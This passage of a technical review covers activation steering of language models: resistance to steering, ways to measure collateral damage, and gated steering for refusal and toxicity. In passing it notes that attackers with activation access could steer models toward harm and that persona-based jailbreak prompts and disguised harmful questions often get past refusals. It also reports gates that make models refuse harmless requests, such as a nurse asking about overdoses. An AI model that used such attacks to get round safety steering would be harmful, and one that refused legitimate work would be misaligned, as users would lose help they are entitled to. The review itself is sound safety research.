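McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether Llama-3.3-70B recovers more often because of its size, its architecture or its training. The only other Llama they tested was an earlier release. They also steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%, which left the largest model more layers to process the disturbance. They chose that layer partly because it made recovery easier to see.

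Other evidence suggests that larger models are harder to steer, though it doesn't involve recovery. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that CAA vectors had less effect in larger versions of Llama 2. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that the range of useful strengths could shrink until every steer is either too weak to last or strong enough to ruin the answer. In its small test, a steer toward "owl" was meant to make Gemma 3 models misidentify a caracara, a type of falcon. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The post tentatively attributes this mainly to larger models storing facts more redundantly.

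A model can also appear to resist steering because the layer was poorly chosen. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steering Gemma-2-2B at layer 22 made it place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

As of December 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of McKenzie and colleagues' study. Most of the study's authors work at AE Studio, which says a grant from the UK AI Security Institute is funding further work.

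### Protection against tampering and interference with safety

McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance to steering could be good or bad for safety. Someone who gains access to a model's activations might steer it toward harmful behaviour, and a model that returned to its task would be harder to misuse. But developers also steer models to make them more honest or less toxic, and the same resistance could undo the effect of that steering.

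Their experiment provides little evidence about either case, because it used only irrelevant subjects. The researchers left out abstract latents on the grounds that models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. Most safety steers are abstract. Honesty and refusal affect how a model answers rather than what it talks about, so a steered answer may never look off topic. If most restarts are reactions to off-topic text, they may rarely interfere with a safety steer or protect against a harmful one.

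The protection also has practical limits. An attacker who can add a steering vector can usually make it stronger or remove the latents that support recovery. A correction may come too late, since a reader can still use harmful instructions that the model retracts a paragraph later.

Developers' own prompts may be a more immediate concern for them. An instruction to stay on track quadrupled recovery from irrelevant steers, so a similar line in a system prompt might weaken a steer the developer added on purpose. McKenzie and colleagues haven't tested this with safety steers, but a developer could check by measuring the steer's effect with and without the instruction.

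## How to measure collateral damage

Estimates of the collateral damage from steering are hard to compare, partly because each team chose its steering strength differently. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj proposes a fixed procedure of setting a limit on accuracy loss in advance, finding the largest steering effect within that limit, and checking the result on new questions. Raj calls the set of largest effects at different limits the behaviour–capability frontier.

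### Choosing a steer within a budget

Raj tested CAA vectors for seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. For each behaviour, one set of questions served to build the vector, a second to choose the settings and a third for the final test. The procedure has four steps:

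1. Choose the layer by its effect on the behaviour alone. Raj tried every layer at m = 1 and −1, then tested nine layers around the best one with m from −2 to 2, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.
2. At that layer, measure how each strength changes accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Reject any strength that may exceed the capability-loss budget on any of the three, and keep the remaining one with the largest behavioural gain. If no strength is both useful and safe, keep m = 0.
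3. Freeze the layer and strength.
4. Test the frozen setting on new questions for the behaviour and for all three benchmarks. It survives if the behavioural gain is clearly above zero and every benchmark stays within budget. A failure doesn't earn a second try.

Choosing the layer first keeps the search small, but it can miss a layer where steering is slightly weaker but does much less damage.

### Why the average loss is not enough

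Suppose steering turns 34 right answers wrong and 26 wrong answers right on a benchmark of 1,500 questions. The model gets 8 fewer questions right, so accuracy falls by 0.53 percentage points, even though 60 answers changed. That drop is within a limit of 1 point on this benchmark, but it might have been larger on another 1,500 questions.

Raj estimates this uncertainty by drawing 1,500 questions at random from the same set, with repeats, recomputing the change in accuracy, and doing this 10,000 times. The lower confidence bound is the value that 2.5% of the results fall below. A simple formula comes close to it:

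lower bound ≈ d − 1.96·√[(c − d²)/n]

Here d is the average change in accuracy, c is the share of questions on which the steer changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and n is the number of questions. With d = −0.0053, c = 0.04 and n = 1,500, the lower bound is −0.0155. The true loss could plausibly be as large as 1.5 points, so the steer meets a 3-point loss budget but not a 1-point one.

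If only the average had to meet the budget, a developer could pass a damaging steer by testing it on too few questions. Requiring the lower bound to meet the budget makes this harder, but a harmless steer can then fail. For example, if a steer loses 30 correct answers and gains 30 on a test of 1,500 questions, the average change is zero but the lower bound is −1.01 points. With a 1-point budget, 1,500 questions is therefore roughly the minimum needed to pass a harmless steer that changes 4% of the answers.

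### How many settings survived

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) give 56 combinations.

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Survived on new questions | Survivors as a share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% |

The behavioural effects carried over well to new questions. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used to choose the settings and 12.4 on the new ones. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept a clear effect, but only 9 stayed within budget on all three benchmarks.

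The low survival rate at 1 point doesn't necessarily mean that most of those steers were harmful. As the example shows, the benchmarks were barely large enough for such a strict budget, and Raj gives a similar caution. The procedure also keeps the strongest effect that meets the budget, so it favours steers that pass narrowly, and these can easily fail on new questions.

The benchmark that limited the steer was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other models, so a developer who protected only MMLU scores would have allowed steers that damaged HellaSwag scores.

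### Damage outside the protected tests

A setting that stays within budget on three benchmarks can still do damage elsewhere. Raj tested the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its solution. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, although the confidence interval supported a decrease in only 14 of the 56 conditions.

The other 42 conditions don't show that steering is safe, because each was tested on only 64 questions. Each question was worth 1.6 points. If steering changes a fifth of the answers, the margin of error is about 11 points, so a 10-point loss wouldn't count as supported. All the conditions used the same 64 questions, so the average is less certain than it would be with 56 separate tests.

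The same settings raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 6.63% on average. The damage grew with the length of the added vector relative to that of a typical activation at the same layer (rank correlation 0.82 for text prediction and 0.57 for GSM8K). Other behaviours need separate checks, such as SteeringSafety or the cross-effect matrix.

Raj chose all the settings using multiple-choice questions, then tested three behaviours in free text. For each behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol rated how strongly the replies to 24 prompts showed it, on a scale from 0 to 4. The scorer was not told which replies came from a steered model.

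| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering away from hallucination appears to have slightly increased it, though nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens in 7 of 24 replies when steered away from refusal, and in 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. Raj dropped those prompts from all three conditions to keep the comparison fair, so the judge never scored the unfinished replies. That makes sense for measuring the steered behaviour, but it removes some of the worst damage from the scores. A test of collateral damage should count a reply that is still unfinished at the token limit as a failure.

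### Separating a vector's meaning from mere disturbance

Steering may change a behaviour score because the steering direction represents that behaviour, or because any sufficiently large disturbance would have changed the score. Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, with 20 vectors of each kind.

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. The second keeps the original examples but shuffles the labels, swapping "with the behaviour" and "without it" in about half of the pairs before averaging. The third is a random vector with its strength adjusted until it disturbs the model's output as much as the real one does. The measure of disturbance is KL divergence:

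KL = sum over all tokens of p·log(p/p′)

where p is a token's probability without steering and p′ its probability with it. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and steering changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. Raj measured it on prompts about the other six behaviours, so that the target behaviour didn't affect the matching.

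Matching on KL is usually fairer than matching on length, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give an approximation for weak steering:

KL ≈ ½·m²·s

where s is how sensitive the output is to the vector's direction. A vector with s = 0.8 reaches a KL of 0.1 at m = 0.5, while one with s = 0.2 needs m = 1. At equal strength, the second would disturb the output only a quarter as much, and beating it would prove little.

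In Raj's results, the real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, measured as a change in probability.

| Control | Average gain of the controls | Settings where the real vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, equal KL | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The last column is more informative because a random direction is as likely to point toward the behaviour as away from it, so the controls' gains largely cancel in the average even when single vectors have strong effects. With 20 vectors per setting, the 97.5th percentile is close to the best of the 20. The real vectors usually exceeded it, which is good evidence that their direction matters, but they did so least often when the controls used shuffled labels.

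Luo, Liang and Xuan found a likely reason, which is that shuffling the labels doesn't always remove the original direction. Suppose three pairs have the differences (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 0). Swapping the labels of the third pair changes the average to (0.33, 0). If the researcher then rescales this average to the original length, the "shuffled" vector is identical to the original.

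Vectors built from shuffled labels can closely resemble the real steering vector, which makes them a flawed control. In a test of an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B, 25.3% of 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real one. The real vector raised the log-odds of the intended answer by 4.23, but four shuffled vectors raised it more, so the real vector failed the strict significance test that the researchers had set in advance. All four had cosine similarities above 0.80 with the real vector. Adding more pairs doesn't solve this problem, because the part that survives shuffling shrinks no faster than the rest of the vector. Anyone who uses this control should therefore report how closely the shuffled vectors resemble the original.

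In 320 attempts, no random vector at the same KL had a larger effect than the real steering vector, but random vectors still raised the log-odds by 1.12 on average. Disturbance alone could therefore produce over a quarter of the real vector's effect. Vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real one produced 73% of its effect. The vector's direction mattered, but many other directions would also have worked. This comparison covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

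### Steers that merely contradict the user

A vector can pass all of these controls and still represent something other than its label. A vector that reduces sycophancy might make the model more truthful or just make it disagree with the user, and either change would help when the user is wrong.

Luo, Liang and Xuan wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user claimed a wrong answer and one in which the user claimed the right answer. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using two scores based on the probabilities each model gave to correct and incorrect answers. When the user was wrong, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations of model and score. When the user was right, steering lowered it in three of the four, which a study that used only mistaken users would have missed.

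Steering succeeded only in Qwen when judged by probabilities, but only in DeepSeek when judged by what the models wrote. Three human raters found that steering raised DeepSeek's rate of stating the correct fact by 17 points when the user was wrong and 3 points when the user was right. In Qwen, the changes were 2 and 0 points. An automatic judge could not replace the raters because its agreement with them was 0.56 on a scale to 1, below the 0.80 minimum set in advance.

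### AxBench's combined score

Most comparisons of steering methods use a single score that rewards the effect and penalises some of the damage. The best-known, which Xu and colleagues also used, comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. It is the harmonic mean of a reply's scores, each 0, 1 or 2, for including the target concept (C), relating to the instruction (I) and being fluent (F):

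total = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

As any of the three scores approaches 0, its reciprocal grows without limit and the total approaches 0, so the benchmark sets the total to 0 whenever a score is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a total of 1.5. A fluent essay on the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a tax question would score 2, 0 and 2, which gives a total of 0, while an ordinary average would give 1.33.

The harmonic mean has to be calculated for each reply before averaging over replies. If one reply scores 2, 0 and 2 and another scores 0, 2 and 2, each has a harmonic mean of 0. Averaging the component scores first would give 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean of 1.2 would hide the fact that both replies failed.

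A total of 0 can also mean either that steering ruined the answer or that it did nothing, since a perfect answer without the concept gets 0 too. To measure damage, a developer needs to see the instruction and fluency scores separately. Wu and colleagues found that the instruction score fell steadily as steering got stronger, for every method whose strength they varied. But that score measures only relevance, so a wrong answer can still get full marks if it addresses the question.

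These omissions can change which method looks best. Prompting averaged 0.89 in the original study, ahead of a trained steering method at 0.54, difference-in-means vectors at 0.24 and sparse autoencoders at 0.17. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later brought sparse autoencoders close to the fine-tuning baseline by using supervision to choose and label the latents. Yang and colleagues found that a newer trained method, A-PSR, beat prompting on the combined score but lost that advantage once they also counted effects on knowledge, maths, safety and bias.

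### Stress tests at a fixed strength

A developer can't retune a steer for every prompt, so Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, fix the strength and change the conditions. They choose the strength with the best effect on separate data, without regard to accuracy, and then apply three pass-or-fail tests. (The paper calls these gates, though they don't control when steering is active.)

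- Control: the average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy on the target must rise by 5 points, and the effect must be fairly consistent between inputs.
- Capability: accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
- Stress: under the worst of the stress conditions, the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its normal value.

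The stress conditions include assigning the model a role, telling it to take a particular stance, relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. They also include translating the questions into Chinese and building the vector from as little as 5% of the examples.

The full verdicts cover refusal in four models, steered with either CAA or ITI, which takes its direction from a trained classifier. All eight combinations failed the control test. Only CAA passed the capability test, and it did so in every model. Only CAA in Gemma 7B passed the stress test. Most of these failures would not have shown up in averages. For example, ITI in Llama 2 13B kept 98% of its normal value on average but 65% in the worst case.

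Some of the verdicts are harsher than the measurements justify. CAA raised the probability of refusal in Llama 2 7B from 0.65 to 0.77, a useful gain, but it failed because the gain was smaller than 0.15. The Base64 test also favours weak steers. It pushed the probability of the target answer to about 0.5 in every model, which is what guessing between two options would give, so the models may have been unable to read the question. A steer that normally gives the target answer a probability of 0.75 then keeps about 65% of that value and fails. CAA passed in Gemma because its normal probability was only 0.58, and the 0.48 it kept under Base64 is 83% of that. Comparing the steered and unsteered models under the same stress would avoid this bias.

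The stress test also measures only the target behaviour, and damage can grow while that behaviour stays the same. Yang and colleagues tested English-trained steers for Gemma 2 2B on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With a difference-in-means vector, the target concept score rose by 0.31 points out of 2 both in English and in the other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others.

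### A test plan for one persona vector

Suppose a developer plans to subtract a persona vector for sycophancy from a model that answers factual questions. The plan needs prompts on which the steer and the task agree, are unrelated and oppose each other. The developer can write all three versions from the same question:

- *Agree*: the user suggests a wrong answer. Resisting the user leads toward the correct one.
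- *Unrelated*: the user asks the question without an opinion.
- *Oppose*: the user suggests the correct answer. Resisting the user leads away from it.

Goyal and Daumé used a similar design when they tested steered models with contradictory, missing and distracting texts. For a humour vector, the three prompts could ask for a funny wedding toast, a solution to an equation and a letter of condolence.

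The developer then proceeds as follows:

1. Split the questions into a tuning set and a test set of at least 1,000, keeping all versions of a question in the same set. Build the vector from other material.
2. Record the scores without steering, and again with a line in the prompt such as "correct me if I am wrong". *On representation steering* recommends always starting with a simple prompting baseline, and if the prompt works well enough, the steer is unnecessary.
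3. On the tuning set, choose the layer by how much the steer reduces agreement with wrong users. Then choose the strength with the largest reduction that keeps the lower confidence bound on accuracy within 3 points for unrelated and opposing prompts separately.
4. Freeze both, and run the test set once. Ask for written answers, count unfinished replies as wrong, and have people check a sample of the scores. Include at least one task that played no part in the tuning, such as GSM8K.
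5. Repeat the test with random vectors matched on KL, and with the persona vector added instead of subtracted, which should increase agreement with the user.
6. Repeat it with reworded prompts, another language and longer conversations, comparing the steered and unsteered models each time.

The test set may need to be larger. If steering changes 15% of the answers to one type of prompt, 1,000 questions give a margin of error of 2.4 points, so any measured average loss above 0.6 points would put the upper end of the margin over a 3-point budget. With 4,000 questions, the margin is 1.2 points.

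These made-up results show why the three types need separate scores:

| Correct answers | No steering | Persona vector subtracted | Random vectors, equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 50% | 80% | 51% |
| Unrelated | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| Oppose | 95% | 70% | 93% |
| Average | 75% | 76% | 74% |

Steering raised accuracy by 30 points when the user was wrong and lowered it by 25 when the user was right. Averaged together, these effects appear as a gain of one point. On unrelated prompts, random vectors lowered accuracy as much as the persona vector did, so that loss looks like general disturbance. When the user was right, random vectors lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so most of the 25-point loss comes from the persona vector's direction, and the model has probably learned to contradict people. Like the average, utility log-odds could miss this loss, because they count both answers as valid.

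The average also weights the three types of prompt as if they were equally common. If users of the deployed model are wrong in 10% of prompts, give no opinion in 50% and are right in 40%, the steer that gained a point in the test would change accuracy by 0.1 × 30 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 25 = −8 points.

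## Steering only when and where it is needed

The sycophancy vector in the last example did harm overall because it acted on every conversation, although only a tenth of users were wrong. A developer could keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm by steering only when the user is wrong, as long as the model's activations reveal which conversations those are. Most gates fit the formula

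h' = h + g·m·v

where g runs from 0, which leaves the activation alone, to 1, which applies the full steer. Ordinary steering keeps g at 1 everywhere. Gated methods make g depend on the request, the token, the single dimension of the activation, or how far the activation already lies along v.

### Choosing which requests to steer

Conditional activation steering (CAST) comes from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It is the method that Luo and colleagues compared with SKOP, not Li and Kasneci's method of the same name. CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, usually for refusal, and the condition vector c represents a kind of request, such as a harmful one. The gate takes the part of the activation that lies along c, called its projection, and computes the cosine similarity between that part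 and the whole activation:

g = 1 if cos(h, projection of h on c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

If h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6, which exceeds a threshold θ of 0.5, so steering turns on. If h = (1, 7), the similarity is 0.14 and steering stays off. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection. At layers where harmful requests have the lower similarity, they reverse the comparison.

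They built the condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, each paired with a harmless instruction. They then searched across layers and thresholds, considering steering both above and below each threshold, for the rule that best separated the two groups. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. They tested the gated refusal vector on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

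| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the gate, the same kind of vector made models refuse harmless prompts as well. The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmless prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples, and many were nothing like a harmful request ("Name two countries that use the Euro"). The researchers also counted only refusals, so the results don't show whether the answers were still correct.

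AlphaSteer, from Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, has no threshold. It replaces the fixed vector with one computed from the activation:

h' = h + m·Δ·h

Here Δ is a matrix trained so that Δ·h is close to zero on ordinary prompts and close to the refusal vector r on malicious ones.

The near-zero edit on ordinary prompts comes from a null-space constraint. The null space of a set of activations consists of the directions at right angles to all of them, which are the directions that those activations never use. If Δ reads only from the null space of ordinary activations, it gives zero for every one of them, whatever it does to other inputs. Sheng and colleagues build Δ in three steps:

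1. Record the last-token activations of many ordinary prompts and find the directions they use least. Real activations use nearly every direction a little, so a fixed share of the least-used directions counts as unused.
2. Make a projection matrix P that keeps only those directions and discards the rest.
3. Record the activations of malicious prompts and fit a matrix that turns P·h into r for each of them, with a penalty on large entries. Δ is this matrix multiplied by P.

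In a two-dimensional example, two ordinary prompts have activations (2, 0) and (5, 0), so the unused direction is the second coordinate. A malicious prompt has activation (3, 1), and the refusal vector r is (−1, 2). The fitted Δ ignores the first coordinate and multiplies r by the second, so at m = 1 the ordinary prompts don't change and the malicious one moves to (2, 3). A new ordinary prompt at (4, 0.2) has a fifth of r added to its activation. AlphaSteer protects ordinary prompts only to the extent that they stay within the directions used by the ordinary prompts in its calibration data.

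Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with CAST on 100 harmful questions, each disguised by seven kinds of attack. The table shows the average share of attacks that each model resisted and its accuracy on GSM8K.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks | Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B: attacks | Gemma 2 9B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 81% | 20.6% | 96% | 24.7% | 79% |
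| Refusal vector, no gate | 100% | 65% | 100% | 1% | 99.4% | 0% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 0% | 67.3% | 0% | 73.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 84% | 97.3% | 95% | 98.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer gave up little of the ungated vector's protection and lost almost no maths accuracy. CAST scored zero on maths in every model. Sheng and colleagues blame its gate, which they think classified the maths problems as malicious. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gate that steers on every prompt is equivalent to ungated steering, and Llama still scored 65% with the ungated vector in the table. The CAST baseline probably also used a more damaging vector or a higher strength, so the zeros may reflect this set-up more than CAST in general.

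### Choosing which tokens to steer

A gate on the whole request treats every token of the answer alike. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, proposed, sets g separately for each token. A probe at each steered layer estimates the probability that the activation belongs to the unwanted behaviour, and that probability becomes the gate:

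g = σ(w·h + b)

A token that the probe rates as 90% likely to be toxic gets 90% of the full steering strength, and one rated at 5% gets 5%. The researchers had no labels for single tokens, so they trained each probe on the average activation of each sentence in a set of 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. If a probe can't distinguish the two groups, its output stays near 0.5 and every token is steered at about half strength, toxic or not.

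In one demonstration, researchers steered a model away from bananas while it continued a story about an old man in a forest. An ungated CAA vector turned the story into computer code. With DSAS, it remained a story even at double the strength.

They then compared methods for reducing toxicity. They set each method to the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table shows the toxicity of each model's output.

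| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| CAA, no gate | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Adding DSAS to CAA reduced toxicity in all three models, because the gate allows stronger steering with no more harm to the user's task. But a gate doesn't guarantee better results. In Gemma, plain CAA at a well-chosen strength did better than both CAST and AlphaSteer. The tiny training sets may have put AlphaSteer at a disadvantage, since its matrix has far more parameters to fit than a probe does.

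A simpler way to leave most tokens unsteered is to fix the steered positions in advance. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains vectors that act on only a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, usually four in total. The model then writes its answer without further edits, but the steering still influences it because attention heads read from the altered tokens. Every request is steered whatever its content, so this isn't a gate in the usual sense. The vectors also have to be trained for these positions. Bao and colleagues found that vectors made for steering the whole text, including difference-in-means vectors, don't simply transfer.

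They steered models toward various concepts while the models solved maths problems from a short version of GSM8K. The table gives accuracy and AxBench's combined steering score, which runs from 0 to 2.

| | Gemma 2 2B: accuracy | Gemma 2 2B: steering | Gemma 2 9B: accuracy | Gemma 2 9B: steering | Qwen2.5 32B: accuracy | Qwen2.5 32B: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | – | 93.0% | – | 97.0% | – |
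| Instruction in the prompt | 61.0% | 1.03 | 88.6% | 1.33 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 10.7% | 0.66 | 8.6% | 0.64 | 6.6% | 0.75 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 0.36 | 68.4% | 0.49 | 78.2% | 1.04 |

Steering every token ruined the solutions, while steering four prompt tokens lowered scores by 19 to 29 points. On a short version of MMLU, Gemma 2 9B showed a much smaller difference, scoring 54.2% with the full-length vector and 55.4% with the prompt-only one. This fits the earlier finding that damage builds up as the model writes out a solution. In the two Gemma models, however, the prompt-only vector had a lower overall steering score on these long prompts. A plain instruction beat both kinds of vector on both measures in all three models.

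When the prompt included a request to leave the concept out, full-length vectors were the hardest to override and steering by instruction was the easiest. Prompt-only vectors offered the better compromise between resistance to overriding and accuracy. Weak resistance is an advantage for a developer who wants the user's explicit request to prevail.

### Choosing which dimensions to steer

CAST and DSAS both add the whole steering vector once their gates open. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAPS* that much of this steering is unnecessary. Some dimensions of the activation carry no information about the unwanted behaviour, and others may already have a harmless value. GAPS therefore adds two gates for each dimension to CAST or DSAS.

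A fixed gate removes uninformative dimensions. For each dimension, the researchers estimate the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random non-toxic one. An estimate of 0.5 means the dimension is uninformative. With 700 examples of each kind, they keep a dimension only if the estimate is below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

A second gate checks each dimension's current value at every generated token. It models the dimension's values in toxic and non-toxic text as two bell curves, and steers only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with means of 2 for toxic text and 0 for non-toxic text. The curves cross at 1, so the gate steers a value of 1.4 but not 0.6.

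Fereidouni and colleagues measured how often two models continued a prompt with toxic text. They again chose the best steering strength that worsened perplexity by no more than 5% and MMLU scores by no more than 3%.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

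Most of the improvement came from the gate that checks current values. With DSAS, this gate alone reduced toxicity to 1.26% in Gemma and 1.86% in Qwen, and the Qwen result was better than the full method's. The gains were smaller when the researchers tried to remove concepts such as "church" or "balloon" from Qwen's text. With CAST, the concept appeared 67% as often as without steering, and GAPS lowered this to 61%.

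The best results came with nearly all of the damage the budget allowed. In Gemma, DSAS with GAPS lowered the average probability of the correct MMLU option from 0.586 to 0.569, a 2.9% drop. GAPS reduced toxicity more for the same damage, but it did not remove the damage. In both this comparison and the DSAS one, the steering strengths appear to have been chosen on the same tests used to report the results, without a check on new data, so the figures probably slightly overstate how well every method works.

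### Steering only below a threshold

Activation capping pushes an activation back harder the further it has drifted. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models in their usual role as helpful assistants.

Researchers had models answer questions as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate, and recorded the average activation for each. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation in its normal role minus the average over the characters it fully adopted. Conversations about coding or editing kept models near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away from that end, and harmful replies were more likely when models were farther from it.

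Capping sets a minimum for the activation's projection on this axis. With v as the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ as the minimum, the rule is

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v = (1, 0) and the minimum projection is τ = 3. An activation of (4, 5) has a projection of 4, so it stays the same. An activation of (1, 5) is 2 below the minimum, so it moves to (3, 5). The second coordinate, which could carry information about the task, doesn't change. Unlike CAA, capping never pushes an activation past the minimum.

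Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply and then ask for something harmful. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Without capping, such prompts succeeded at least 65% of the time in every model they studied, so with capping they would still succeed at least about 26% of the time.

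Lu and colleagues tested capabilities with IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (knowledge), GSM8K (maths) and EQ-Bench (emotional understanding). They report no loss of performance at the chosen settings, and some settings raised scores slightly. The evidence is encouraging because the tests cover written solutions as well as multiple choice, and the models are larger than those in most steering studies. But the researchers chose the layers and the minimum using the same tests, and ranked settings by the sum of the changes, so a gain on one test could offset a loss on another.

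The best value for the minimum, τ, was close to the average projection of normal assistant replies. If those replies are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the minimum and get a small push. Capping therefore seems to work by making most edits tiny, rather than by leaving normal replies alone.

### What a gate saves when few requests need steering

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests need steering. A gate catches 95% of them and misfires on 3% of the others.

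| | Needs steering | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 95 | 297 | 392 |
| Not steered | 5 | 9,603 | 9,608 |

If steering lowers accuracy by 20 points, ordinary requests lose an average of 20 points without the gate and 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points with it. The expected number of ordinary requests that steering turns from right to wrong falls from 1,980 to about 59. Still, 297 of the 392 steered requests, or 76%, didn't need steering. To reduce that share to 50%, the gate could trigger steering on no more than 0.96% of ordinary requests.

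Although the average loss is 0.6 points, most users lose nothing and the 297 lose the full 20. Those 297 are unlikely to be a random sample, because a gate for harmful requests will misfire mostly on requests that resemble harmful ones. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about crime could face this loss every day.

Published tests can make a gate look more precise than it would be in use. In Lee and colleagues' test, almost half of the prompts were harmful, and about 97% of the prompts Hermes 2 Pro refused were harmful. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the refusal rate for each kind stayed the same, the model would refuse 83 harmful prompts and 238 harmless ones out of 10,000, so only 26% of the prompts it refused would be harmful.

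GAPS has a similar weakness, because its value check assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a lower prior where most text is harmless. In the bell-curve example, a prior of 1% moves the threshold from 1 to about 3.3. Few harmless values exceed that, but about 90% of toxic ones fall below it and would not be steered. The right prior is probably between 1% and 50%, since GAPS acts only after another gate has opened. If that gate were as precise as the one in the table, 24% of what it let through would need steering, and the threshold would be about 1.6.

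Gates that check every token have more chances to misfire. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a misfire, 18% of 200-token answers would contain at least one. In DSAS, a misfire might mean one badly edited token. CAST can also respond to generated text, and once its condition is met, it steers all the tokens that follow.

### Look-alikes and unfamiliar requests

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested gates on requests close to the boundary. For each of four models they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had actually answered. Another model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless look-alikes. Half of the look-alikes kept the structure of the original, and half reused its alarming words in a harmless question. The researchers compared CAST, AlphaSteer, ungated refusal steering and AdaSteer,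 which scales the steer by a measure of harmfulness. These are the results for two of the models:

| | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: look-alikes not refused | Llama 8B: MMLU | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: look-alikes not refused | Gemma 4B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
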